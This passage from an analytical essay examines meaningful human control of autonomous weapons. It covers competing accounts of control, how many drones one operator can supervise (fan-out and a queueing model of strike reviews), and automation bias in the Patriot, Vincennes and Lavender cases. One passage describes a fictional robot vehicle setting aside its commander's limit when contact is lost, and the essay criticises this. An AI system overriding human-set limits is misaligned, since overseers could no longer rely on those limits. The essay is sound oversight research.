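Ekelhof thinks these accounts pay too much attention to the person operating the weapon. Her post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound at night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the civilian harm, a recommended weapon and a weather forecast. The pilot flies to within range, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb. The pilot probably never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

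Ekelhof argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that any analysis of control should begin with how militaries choose targets in practice. She concludes that control is spread across the intelligence staff, lawyers, commanders and others who develop and approve the target. If control has to belong to the person who releases the weapon, even an ordinary air strike may not be under meaningful control.

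Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had used the same process to defend autonomous weapons. The paper argued that such a weapon can lawfully carry out targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if people follow steps like NATO's and decide when and how to use it in the circumstances.

The comparison with the F-16 holds only in part. The pilot did not choose the compound, but somebody did, and others checked it. In the radar example, an intelligence officer may have chosen the radar signatures, a lawyer may have approved the search area and a planner may have estimated the traffic, but nobody chose the particular radar that the munition hits, and those decisions combined do not amount to choosing it.

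Ekelhof's view is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for control than for deciding how much is enough. In the farmland case, it directs attention to whether anyone on the staff checked the road and whether the officer received that information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a related objection to Roorda. The procedure tells commanders to assess everything that an autonomous weapon adds to their work, including how its software handles interference, but they doubt that this instruction is enough to make commanders able to do so properly.

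### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control". They define control as direct oversight of a system and the ability to intervene in what it does. They object that such control defeats the purpose of autonomy and depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack.

Hepworth and colleagues would give a machine the kind of order used in *mission command*, a practice that grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and leaves them to decide how. Hepworth and colleagues credit the term "meaningful human command" to Kate Devitt, who used it in 2023 for instructions that commanders give in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

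Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7 percent, but the vehicle has no radio signal. It takes the detour anyway, because this best serves the aim of saving the soldier, and the commander approves once the message gets through.

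This outcome is good for an ambulance but worrying for a weapon. If software can set aside a limit when it loses contact, an officer cannot rely on that limit before launch. If the munition has found no radar after two hours, nobody should want it to extend its own search by 7 percent, even if its software calculates that the aircraft still need protection. Human subordinates can also go beyond their orders, but an army can punish them if they use poor judgment in doing so.

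The proposal is easier to defend if some limits are absolute. The officer could then specify the purpose, the radar types, the two hours and a distance to keep from the villages, and still be in command even though nobody can intervene. But a munition that only matches signals can make little use of a statement of purpose. Hepworth and colleagues say that command requires machines with more autonomy than those that perform a few actions in very constrained settings. Their account therefore suits a more complicated munition than the example's, which would be harder to predict.

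Objections to requiring the power to intervene apply to only some accounts of control. Horowitz and Scharre do not require that power, and Boulanin and colleagues require it only where necessary.

None of these authors has ruled on this exact example, so the verdicts below are inferences from their conditions.

| Account | Desert, surveyed that morning | Farmland with a road and villages | What would change the verdict |
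|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (the group) | Probably not controlled | Not controlled | A much shorter flight over a known site |
| Sharkey | Not controlled | Not controlled | A link, a view of the target and time to deliberate |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | Not controlled | What the officer knows about the traffic and villages |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Controlled if no civilians can arrive in time | Not controlled | A short flight soon after a check of the road |
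| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled if someone understands the munition and accepts responsibility | Not controlled | Whether civilians can be near a radar; what the officer believes the munition can do |
| Ekelhof | Depends on the staff's work | Depends on the staff's work | Whether anyone checked the area and told the officer |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Commanded, if the munition can follow the order | Commanded only if its limits also protect civilians | How clear the order is and what the munition can do with it |

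### Stepping in or setting limits

The accounts disagree mainly over what a person must be able to do after launch. For Sharkey and ICRAC, control is the power to decide on or stop an attack as it happens. Horowitz and Scharre, as well as Roorda, hold that a person can exercise control beforehand by choosing where, when and how to use the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues combine the two views.

Accounts of what human control requires differ partly because people disagree about what control is for. Horowitz and Scharre point out that some people see it as a way to make weapons comply with existing law, while others see it as an additional requirement. If an officer can be confident of a lawful strike without a radio link, the first group has no reason to insist on one, but the second still might.

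A common objection to requiring intervention is that it would rule out weapons that nobody considers uncontrolled, such as arrows and artillery shells, which cannot be called back in flight. This is a good argument against requiring an abort switch on every weapon. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place somebody chose, so there is little time for the facts to change, whereas the munition flies for two hours and selects the place itself.

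Jamming raises a more serious problem. If the munition must have a link, its designers have to decide what it does when the link fails. If it attacks anyway, the requirement achieves nothing when it matters most. If it aborts, the enemy can protect every radar with a jammer. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* adds that requiring a person to authorise each attack removes much of the advantage of autonomy. It does, but an army may make fewer mistaken strikes in return, provided that people can supervise the weapons well enough to catch mistakes.

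The best objection to relying on limits set before launch is that the officer cannot act on what they learn later. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must call off or pause an attack once they can see that its target is civilian or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose that 20 minutes after launch a surveillance aircraft shows refugees stopping beside one of the radars. An officer with a link to the munition must call it off, while an officer without one cannot stop it from attacking that radar. It would be strange if choosing a weapon that nobody could recall gave the second officer better control of the attack or a lighter duty.

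Time limits are also easy to get around. UNIDIR asked whether an army would reactivate a weapon each time its permitted period ended. Twelve munitions launched one after another, each staying within its two-hour limit, could cover the square for a whole day. The limit would be meaningful only if someone checked the area again before every launch. None of these accounts sets a maximum time, but the 1907 Hague convention on sea mines, which UNIDIR cites as a precedent, does. It requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

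A single time limit would suit the radar example badly, because two hours can be reasonable over a desert and ten minutes can be reckless beside a busy road. It makes more sense to limit the flight to the time for which the officer's information is likely to stay accurate. For a longer flight, the officer would need a communications link to the munition or a different weapon. Under this rule, the munition could search the desert for two hours if nobody could reach the area in that time, but the officer could not launch it over the farmland without knowing what was on the road.

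This compromise would not satisfy someone who shares Asaro's view that a person must consider the reasons for each killing. That objection is weaker when the weapon targets radars rather than people, although a radar's crew may also die. Boulanin and colleagues likewise say that ethical concerns may justify stricter limits on weapons used against people than the law requires.

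## How many weapons one person can supervise

If human control depends on a person stepping in after launch, that person needs enough time to do it. Armies are making this harder by giving each operator more weapons. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group has put one operator in charge of a raid by five bomber drones because Ukraine is short of soldiers. Chinese state television has shown a test and said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones in it.

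### Attention per machine

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate effectively *fan-out*. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich calculated it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps doing its job acceptably after the operator stops attending to it. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to put it back on track. Fan-out is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one.

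Suppose a robot can operate unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. The operator can attend to nine others before the first one needs attention again, so the fan-out is 10. If each robot needs 45 seconds of attention, the operator has time for only two others, and the fan-out is 3.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that obstacles shorten neglect time, and that operators who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to. Interaction time grows as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

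A weapon's neglect time depends mostly on what its operator must check. An autopilot might keep a drone on course for an hour, so an operator who only had to monitor its flight could supervise many drones. But if the operator must also know whether a civilian car has stopped beside the target, their information may be out of date within a minute. The drone's neglect time would then be a minute, and one person could supervise far fewer drones.

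Most estimates of how many machines one person can supervise are around 10 for search and inspection, where a late response wastes time but does not kill anyone. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* gave a formula for measuring the limit, which researchers still use. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that people gained little from having more than about eight robots in a simulated search task, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that found a limit of eight to 12. In the pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), which tested ways of supervising inspection drones, an operator needed about 51 seconds to replan a route, 38 seconds to take manual control and only five seconds to handle a take-off after charging. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and about half of those occasions were take-offs. These figures imply a limit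 of roughly nine to 12 drones.

### Machines that wait

The formula assumes that robots never need help at the same moment and that the operator always notices when one needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected for this by adding waiting time to interaction time before dividing. If the robot that needs 10 seconds of attention typically waits 20 seconds to get it, fan-out falls from 10 to 4.

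To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, so the operator was on the loop.

Most of the waiting time, 63 percent in an easier session and 72 percent in a harder one, occurred because people had not noticed that an aircraft needed their attention. In the harder session, including waiting time cut the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36 percent with the veto version and by as much as 67 percent with another. One version warned people about upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users spent so long improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft,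 and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users were not effectively controlling even four.

Each version had only three participants, so the exact percentages mean little. But even people who only had to veto strikes and adjust plans missed things, which is a reason to doubt that automation solves the problem by itself.

The number of drones can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to say which of four colours it was. Adding or removing a few drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. Compared with no change, people did worse after the number rose by eight and better after it fell by eight. A supervisor may therefore be least reliable just after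 a second wave of drones arrives. The task was very simple, though, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this kind of monitoring.

### A queue of strike requests

This example uses invented numbers to show how waiting affects strikes. Ten drones are searching for enemy vehicles, and each sends the operator a possible target to review about once every ten minutes. Together they send about one request a minute, at random times. A review takes 45 seconds on average, but review times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long. The operator handles requests in the order they arrive. Each chance to strike lasts 60 seconds, until the vehicle reaches cover.

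The simple formula divides ten minutes by 45 seconds, which suggests that one person could handle about 13 of these drones. With ten drones, the operator is free a quarter of the time, but requests take three minutes on average to clear and only about 28 percent are answered in time. This happens because requests tend to bunch together, and an operator who falls behind takes a while to catch up.

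In standard queueing theory, if requests arrive at a rate of λ per minute and the operator can review μ per minute, the average time to clear one is 1/(μ − λ). Here λ is 1 and μ is 60/45, or about 1.33, which gives three minutes. The share cleared within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t), or 28 percent for one minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite research showing that people perform much worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. This operator is busy 75 percent of the time, so the real share would probably be lower.

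An operator with only one of these drones and a request every ten minutes would answer about 71 percent of requests in time. Fewer requests would barely raise that share, because about a quarter of reviews take longer than a minute even when the operator starts immediately.

The system's default determines what happens to requests the operator doesn't answer in time. In an hour, ten drones send about 60 requests and the operator answers about 17 in time. The other 43 lead to no strike with a human in the loop, but with a human on the loop they all lead to strikes that nobody has finished reviewing, assuming that each drone attacks when its 60 seconds run out. If one request in 10 concerned a civilian vehicle, about four of those strikes each hour would hit civilian vehicles. Better judgement by the operator would not prevent these attacks, because the operator would not get to the requests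 in time.

An operator on the loop who was falling behind could order all the drones to hold fire, if the link to them was working. This would in effect put a human back in the loop. The army would then lose about 70 percent of its chances to strike, so it has a strong reason to keep the operator on the loop instead.

It could also change something else about the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Share of requests the operator answers in time |
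|---|---|
| Ten drones, one operator | 28% |
| The operator drops each request as soon as its 60 seconds are up | 61% |
| A second operator shares the queue | 68% |
| One drone instead of ten | 71% |
| Each target stays exposed for ten minutes instead of one | 96% |
| Reviews take 10 seconds on average instead of 45 | 99% |

The last change is the easiest to make and the most worrying. It gets nearly every request answered, but people who rush are more likely to accept whatever the software proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. The ten-minute targets are a better solution where the army can choose them, because a parked launcher leaves time for a proper review that a lorry driving towards a tunnel does not.

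Much of the delay comes from requests arriving close together. If requests arrived exactly one minute apart and every review took 45 seconds, the operator would answer all of them in time. Planners can sometimes space out the requests from drones flying to known places, but drones that search send requests whenever they find something. A convoy of six lorries could produce six requests at once.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

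The best evidence that one person can direct far more than a dozen robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) say in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

The trial took place in November 2021 in a mock town used for army training at Fort Campbell. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and ground robots to search buildings, find an important target and secure it. In one two-hour session, a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated. The count covers most of the session, so fewer may have been moving at any one moment.

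Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software estimated their workload every five seconds. Across 12 sessions, only about 3 percent of some 12,000 estimates were above the threshold for overload, but these were clustered. The share reached 16 percent during 35 minutes when important visitors were watching, and the longest continuous overload, during a communications failure, lasted more than four minutes. In the queue example, the operator would receive about four requests in that time.

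Only two people acted as commander, and both had helped build the system. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they estimated the visual part of the workload using a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. This is a serious gap because the commander's job is largely visual.

More importantly for weapons, nobody had to tell soldiers from civilians, because printed tags stood in for enemies, bystanders and explosives. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up what it represented and triggered any response. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system recognising real objects might make more mistakes, which might increase the commander's workload. Their team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact.

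The commanders' comments fit the idea behind fan-out. Mission plans prepared in advance took little effort to run. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to pick suitable robots and had to select each one by hand. The trial is therefore good evidence that one trained person can direct the movements of about 100 robots if they rarely have to think about any particular robot. It did not test whether that person could review the targets of 100 robots.

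### Three, five, 96 and 200

The ratios of weapons to operators that armies report are hard to compare because the operators do different jobs. The lowest recent figure is three drones to one operator, from DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026). It describes an American unit with 11 drones, where swarm software linked three so that one operator could fly them.

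The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes most clearly what an operator does, although the drones carry cargo, not weapons. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plots routes that keep the drones from colliding. They take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. According to the ministry, the technology helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

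Under this system a person still attends to each delivery, because the drones set off at intervals. If each arrival took three minutes of manual flying, five drones would need 15 minutes of attention, and planners could space the departures to allow for that. The same method could work for bombers attacking targets that people had already chosen, so Mukhina's report of five bombers per pilot is believable for that kind of raid. The same ratio would be much less reassuring if the bombers were looking for their own targets.

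The Chinese figures are far higher but less informative. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports that the figure of more than 200 drones came from a test by the military's National University of Defense Technology, which state television showed on 20 January 2026. The state-owned company CETC claims that one person can control 96 drones. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes a video in which CETC's engineers say the drones can continue without a signal and "operate entirely on their own without human controls".

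If the drones have no signal, nobody is supervising them, whatever the ratio. CETC's figure would then describe how many drones a person can send on a mission, a number with no obvious upper limit. Neither claim comes with a published error rate or a count of the targets the operator had to approve. The American and Ukrainian reports also lack error rates.

### Orders for the whole group

Supporters of swarms can answer that fan-out is the wrong measure, because a commander does not need to manage each machine. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method, tested in the OFFSET exercises, in which a user marks the important areas on a tablet and the robots communicate to divide the search among themselves. One instruction covers all the robots, so adding another creates almost no extra work for the user.

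Hepworth and colleagues make a military version of this argument in their case for "meaningful human command". They argue that close control conflicts with delegation even in human teams, where junior commanders need the freedom to act. A colonel does not approve every shot a battalion fires, but few people would say the colonel has lost control of it.

Whether this works for a swarm depends on what the commander needs to know. A commander who spends 15 minutes planning a search with 100 drones has an average of nine seconds to think about each one. But some facts apply to all the drones, so the commander only needs to check them once, such as whether the area contains a village, whether fog will interfere with the cameras, or whether friendly troops are nearby.

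The number of weapons does matter when a decision depends on facts about a particular target. A commander planning an attack cannot know whether a lorry that one of the drones finds an hour later will be carrying rockets or furniture, or whether its driver will be surrendering. A colonel can leave such questions to soldiers, who look at what they are shooting at and can be punished for ignoring what they see. When a swarm acts on a single order, no person looks at the targets. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment of the principles for delegating to human subordinates, which found that mutual trust does not apply to machines and that shared understanding and initiative apply only in part.

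A single order covering many targets is easiest to defend when facts about individual targets hardly matter. When a crew puts Aegis in its automatic mode, it has in effect given one order about everything that meets the criteria it set. This is reasonable during a missile attack on the open sea, where almost anything that meets those criteria is a missile. Such an order is much harder to justify on a road with civilian traffic, and adding drones makes the problem worse because each one can find more vehicles that nobody will check.

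An army could combine the two approaches by giving drones one order to fly and search, but requiring a person to approve each strike. The number of drones would then matter much less than how often they found something. Two hundred drones over an empty desert might send one request an hour, which one person could review carefully. Three drones over a busy road could send more than anyone could handle. A limit of, for example, five weapons per operator would be too strict in the first case and too lax in the second. A more sensible rule would require enough operators for the expected number of requests, and require the weapon to hold fire if nobody answers.

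The drawback, as with any requirement for a link, is that jamming would cost the army the strike, just as a busy operator does.

### Counting the strikes nobody reviewed

None of these studies measured how the number of weapons per person affects the number of wrongful strikes. Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting, Hunt and colleagues measured whether people noticed a missing dot, and Adams and colleagues measured effort. Someone could manage 100 robots without feeling overloaded and still miss most of their mistakes.

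A useful experiment would give trained soldiers who had not built the system 1, 5, 20 or 100 drones, with real camera images of vehicles and people whose identity the testers knew. Some requests would come in bunches, and the link would sometimes fail. The soldiers would work under three arrangements: approving each strike, vetoing strikes, and giving one order to the group. For each combination, the testers would record three things:

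- the share of requests that someone finished reviewing before the chance to strike ended
- the number of attacks on civilians or surrendering soldiers for every 100 attacks
- the number of lawful targets that escaped

If giving one order to a group of 20 drones led to no more wrongful attacks per 100 than assigning a pilot to each drone, protecting civilians would be little reason to require individual review. If wrongful attacks rose as each operator took on more drones, the results would show roughly where to set the limit for that kind of terrain and target. Armies that already use group control could begin without an experiment, by logging when each request arrived, when a person opened it and when the weapon struck.

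## Whether supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

Even a supervisor with plenty of time and only one weapon to watch can approve a bad strike. People who oversee automatic systems miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one cause may not address another.

### Trust, awareness and practice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias, or relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies, can persist even when other information contradicts the system. It leads to two sorts of error. Someone may follow bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a lorry because the software has labelled it a rocket launcher. They may also fail to act because the software gave no alert, for example by overlooking a family in a courtyard who have no box around them on the screen.

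A supervisor who distrusts the software can still fail by losing track of what is going on. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot air defence system, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people who no longer control a system directly are slower to notice when something is wrong and take longer to resume control. An Army general described the job to Hawley's colleagues as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

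Loss of practice develops more slowly. Automation takes over the routine work that would build operators' skill and leaves them the unusual cases. Hawley says simulators only partly make up for this, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would need to step in.

More accurate software can make supervision worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program gets 10 targets in 100 wrong and its supervisor catches half of the mistakes, so five get through. A better program gets only one in 100 wrong, but its supervisor has learned to trust it and catches only one mistake in 10. Fewer than one in 100 now gets through, but almost none of that improvement comes from the supervisor.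 An army could reasonably prefer the second arrangement, but it could not reasonably cite the supervisor as the reason the weapon is safe.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait while a US Army Patriot battery nearby watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the accident that followed.

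As the Tornado began to descend, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer relied on the aircraft's flight path and other signs, including its failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

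The crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery might still have identified the aircraft by a simpler IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded that code. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

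The crew learned very little from getting no reply to their IFF query, because the computer had already counted IFF silence as one sign of a missile. They needed a different source of information, or more time. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the faulty IFF and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed both the rules and training among eight contributory factors. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on how to recognise false alarms. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from an individual's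 automation bias, because the organisation tells people to trust the machine too much.

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

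Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. More scepticism of the computer might not have helped, since the officer did not realise that the order would launch a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considered unfair hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

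The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The panel said that a largely automatic protocol with operators who trusted the system suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in which the two shootdowns happened, and it recommended giving operators more control.

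### When the machine's data were right

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The aircraft was climbing, but crew members called out that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. It was transmitting a civilian IFF code, but one crew member reported a military code, which had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied only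 on the system's data.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject good automated advice, but they overstate what Aegis did when they write that it had correctly identified an airliner. Aegis showed the right height and IFF code, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The large screens did not show whether the aircraft was climbing, so during the battle someone had to compare successive height readings on a small display. The crew seem to have misread the data because they expected an attack, not because they distrusted the computer.

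The *Vincennes* case is a strong reason not to assume that a human decision is safer than an automatic one. It does not show that Aegis would have done better alone, since that would have depended on the criteria the crew had given it. People might want operators to question the machine more because of Patriot, or to question their own impressions more because of the *Vincennes*. Both concerns are reasons for operators to check a target's height and IFF code before firing, and for a display that makes this easy.

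### Testing people with bad advice

Accident reports are a poor measure of how often supervisors catch errors, because they leave out the errors that someone noticed in time. Experiments can count both the errors supervisors catch and the ones they miss.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a proposed aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then gave each two problems on paper that involved choosing which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. On one problem the students saw only the options, and on the other they also saw the computer's ranking of the three possible missiles. For half the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because it ignored a piece of intelligence they had received.

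The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but it had no significant overall effect on their accuracy (p = 0.222). With the ranking, they made significantly more mistakes when its first choice was wrong (p = 0.024). This fits automation bias, but using the extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder, and Cummings and Guerlain say the result does not establish the cause. They nevertheless decided that the next prototype should list the missiles that could reach a target without recommending one.

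Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of each one's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received a second opinion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

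People changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, rose to 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough about a technology to be impressed by it but not enough to see its limits.

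These percentages measure how readily people changed their minds, and doing so is sensible when the advice is right. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five untimed practice rounds, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the survey is better evidence about who trusts AI than about whether trained operators catch its errors.

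Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using the easier pictures, in which a careful viewer could see the right answer.

| | Public, 2022 | West Point cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
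| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, out of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people | +26.6 points | −6.9 points |

The estimated chances are about twice the raw rates because the AI was wrong in only about half the trials. These estimates still understate how persuasive the AI was, because people whose first answer was wrong had no right answer to give up. If first answers were right as often as they were during practice, bad advice changed roughly 10 percent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 percent of the public's.

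The cadets did much better, but it is unclear why. They were volunteers at a selective academy and answered three years later. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, although their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think training helped but say they cannot prove it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. The AI was right only about half the time, so this would mean people rejected roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. But the figure appears to count everyone who kept their first answer, including people who already agreed with the AI, so it is poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

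Everyone in these surveys gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification first, and an officer approving a list of targets starts from the list. People who have not formed their own view may be easier to mislead, so 8 percent could be too low for cadets doing that kind of work. The experiment also could not measure what people miss when the software raises no alert.

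### Approving names and places from a list

Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, but it matters here because armies present the person who approves each target as the safeguard. Approval gives a court somebody to question, which may narrow the responsibility gap Sparrow described. But it protects civilians only if that person can recognise a bad recommendation and is willing to reject it.

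In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, a system that reportedly listed people, whereas Habsora proposes places to bomb. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about its use in Gaza, where it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said that early in the war they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said that the army had manually checked a sample and knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

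If that description is right, the check could not have caught most of the errors. A man who had taken over a militant's old phone, or who shared a militant's name, would pass the check. At an error rate of 10 percent, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it, though nobody has shown that the army attacked everyone on the list.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They write that Lavender's use instead reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before an attack.

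Neither account includes records of how long the reviews took or how many names the officers rejected. The officers' testimony is serious evidence because they described their own work, but they were few and anonymous. Kahn and colleagues' explanation also offers limited reassurance. If commanders knew about a 10 percent error rate and accepted it, a reviewer with ten minutes instead of 20 seconds might still have approved many of the same people, because the fault would lie with the standard of evidence, which a more careful reviewer could not correct.

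The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Relying on a Bloomberg report from early March, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The system reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that had previously taken hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. This is good evidence that AI sped up targeting, but Kahn and colleagues do not report how many targets the software proposed, how long people reviewed them or how often they rejected them. Speed alone does not show that the reviews were careless, because software can also save time by finding records that a careful analyst would want.

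Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Many of those people presumably did work that a computer does better, but some might have noticed that a building on the target list had become a clinic. An army that cuts its staff this much relies more on the few who remain and on the accuracy of its records.

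### What helps

Some evidence supports *training*. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported an experiment in which people who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from a simulated flight aid, but were no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to flag. The cadets' results also suggest that training helps, though less directly.

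After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like the two shootdowns to their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He thought the training was still too short and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient, problems that a short course on automation bias would not fix.

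*Displays of uncertainty* could help an operator decide when to look harder. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed that their adviser had been extensively tested, while the matched members of the public paid little attention to this. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, but the label carried no information in this experiment, because the advice was equally likely to be right under either description. A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate in the conditions where the weapon operates, and an army would have to test that.

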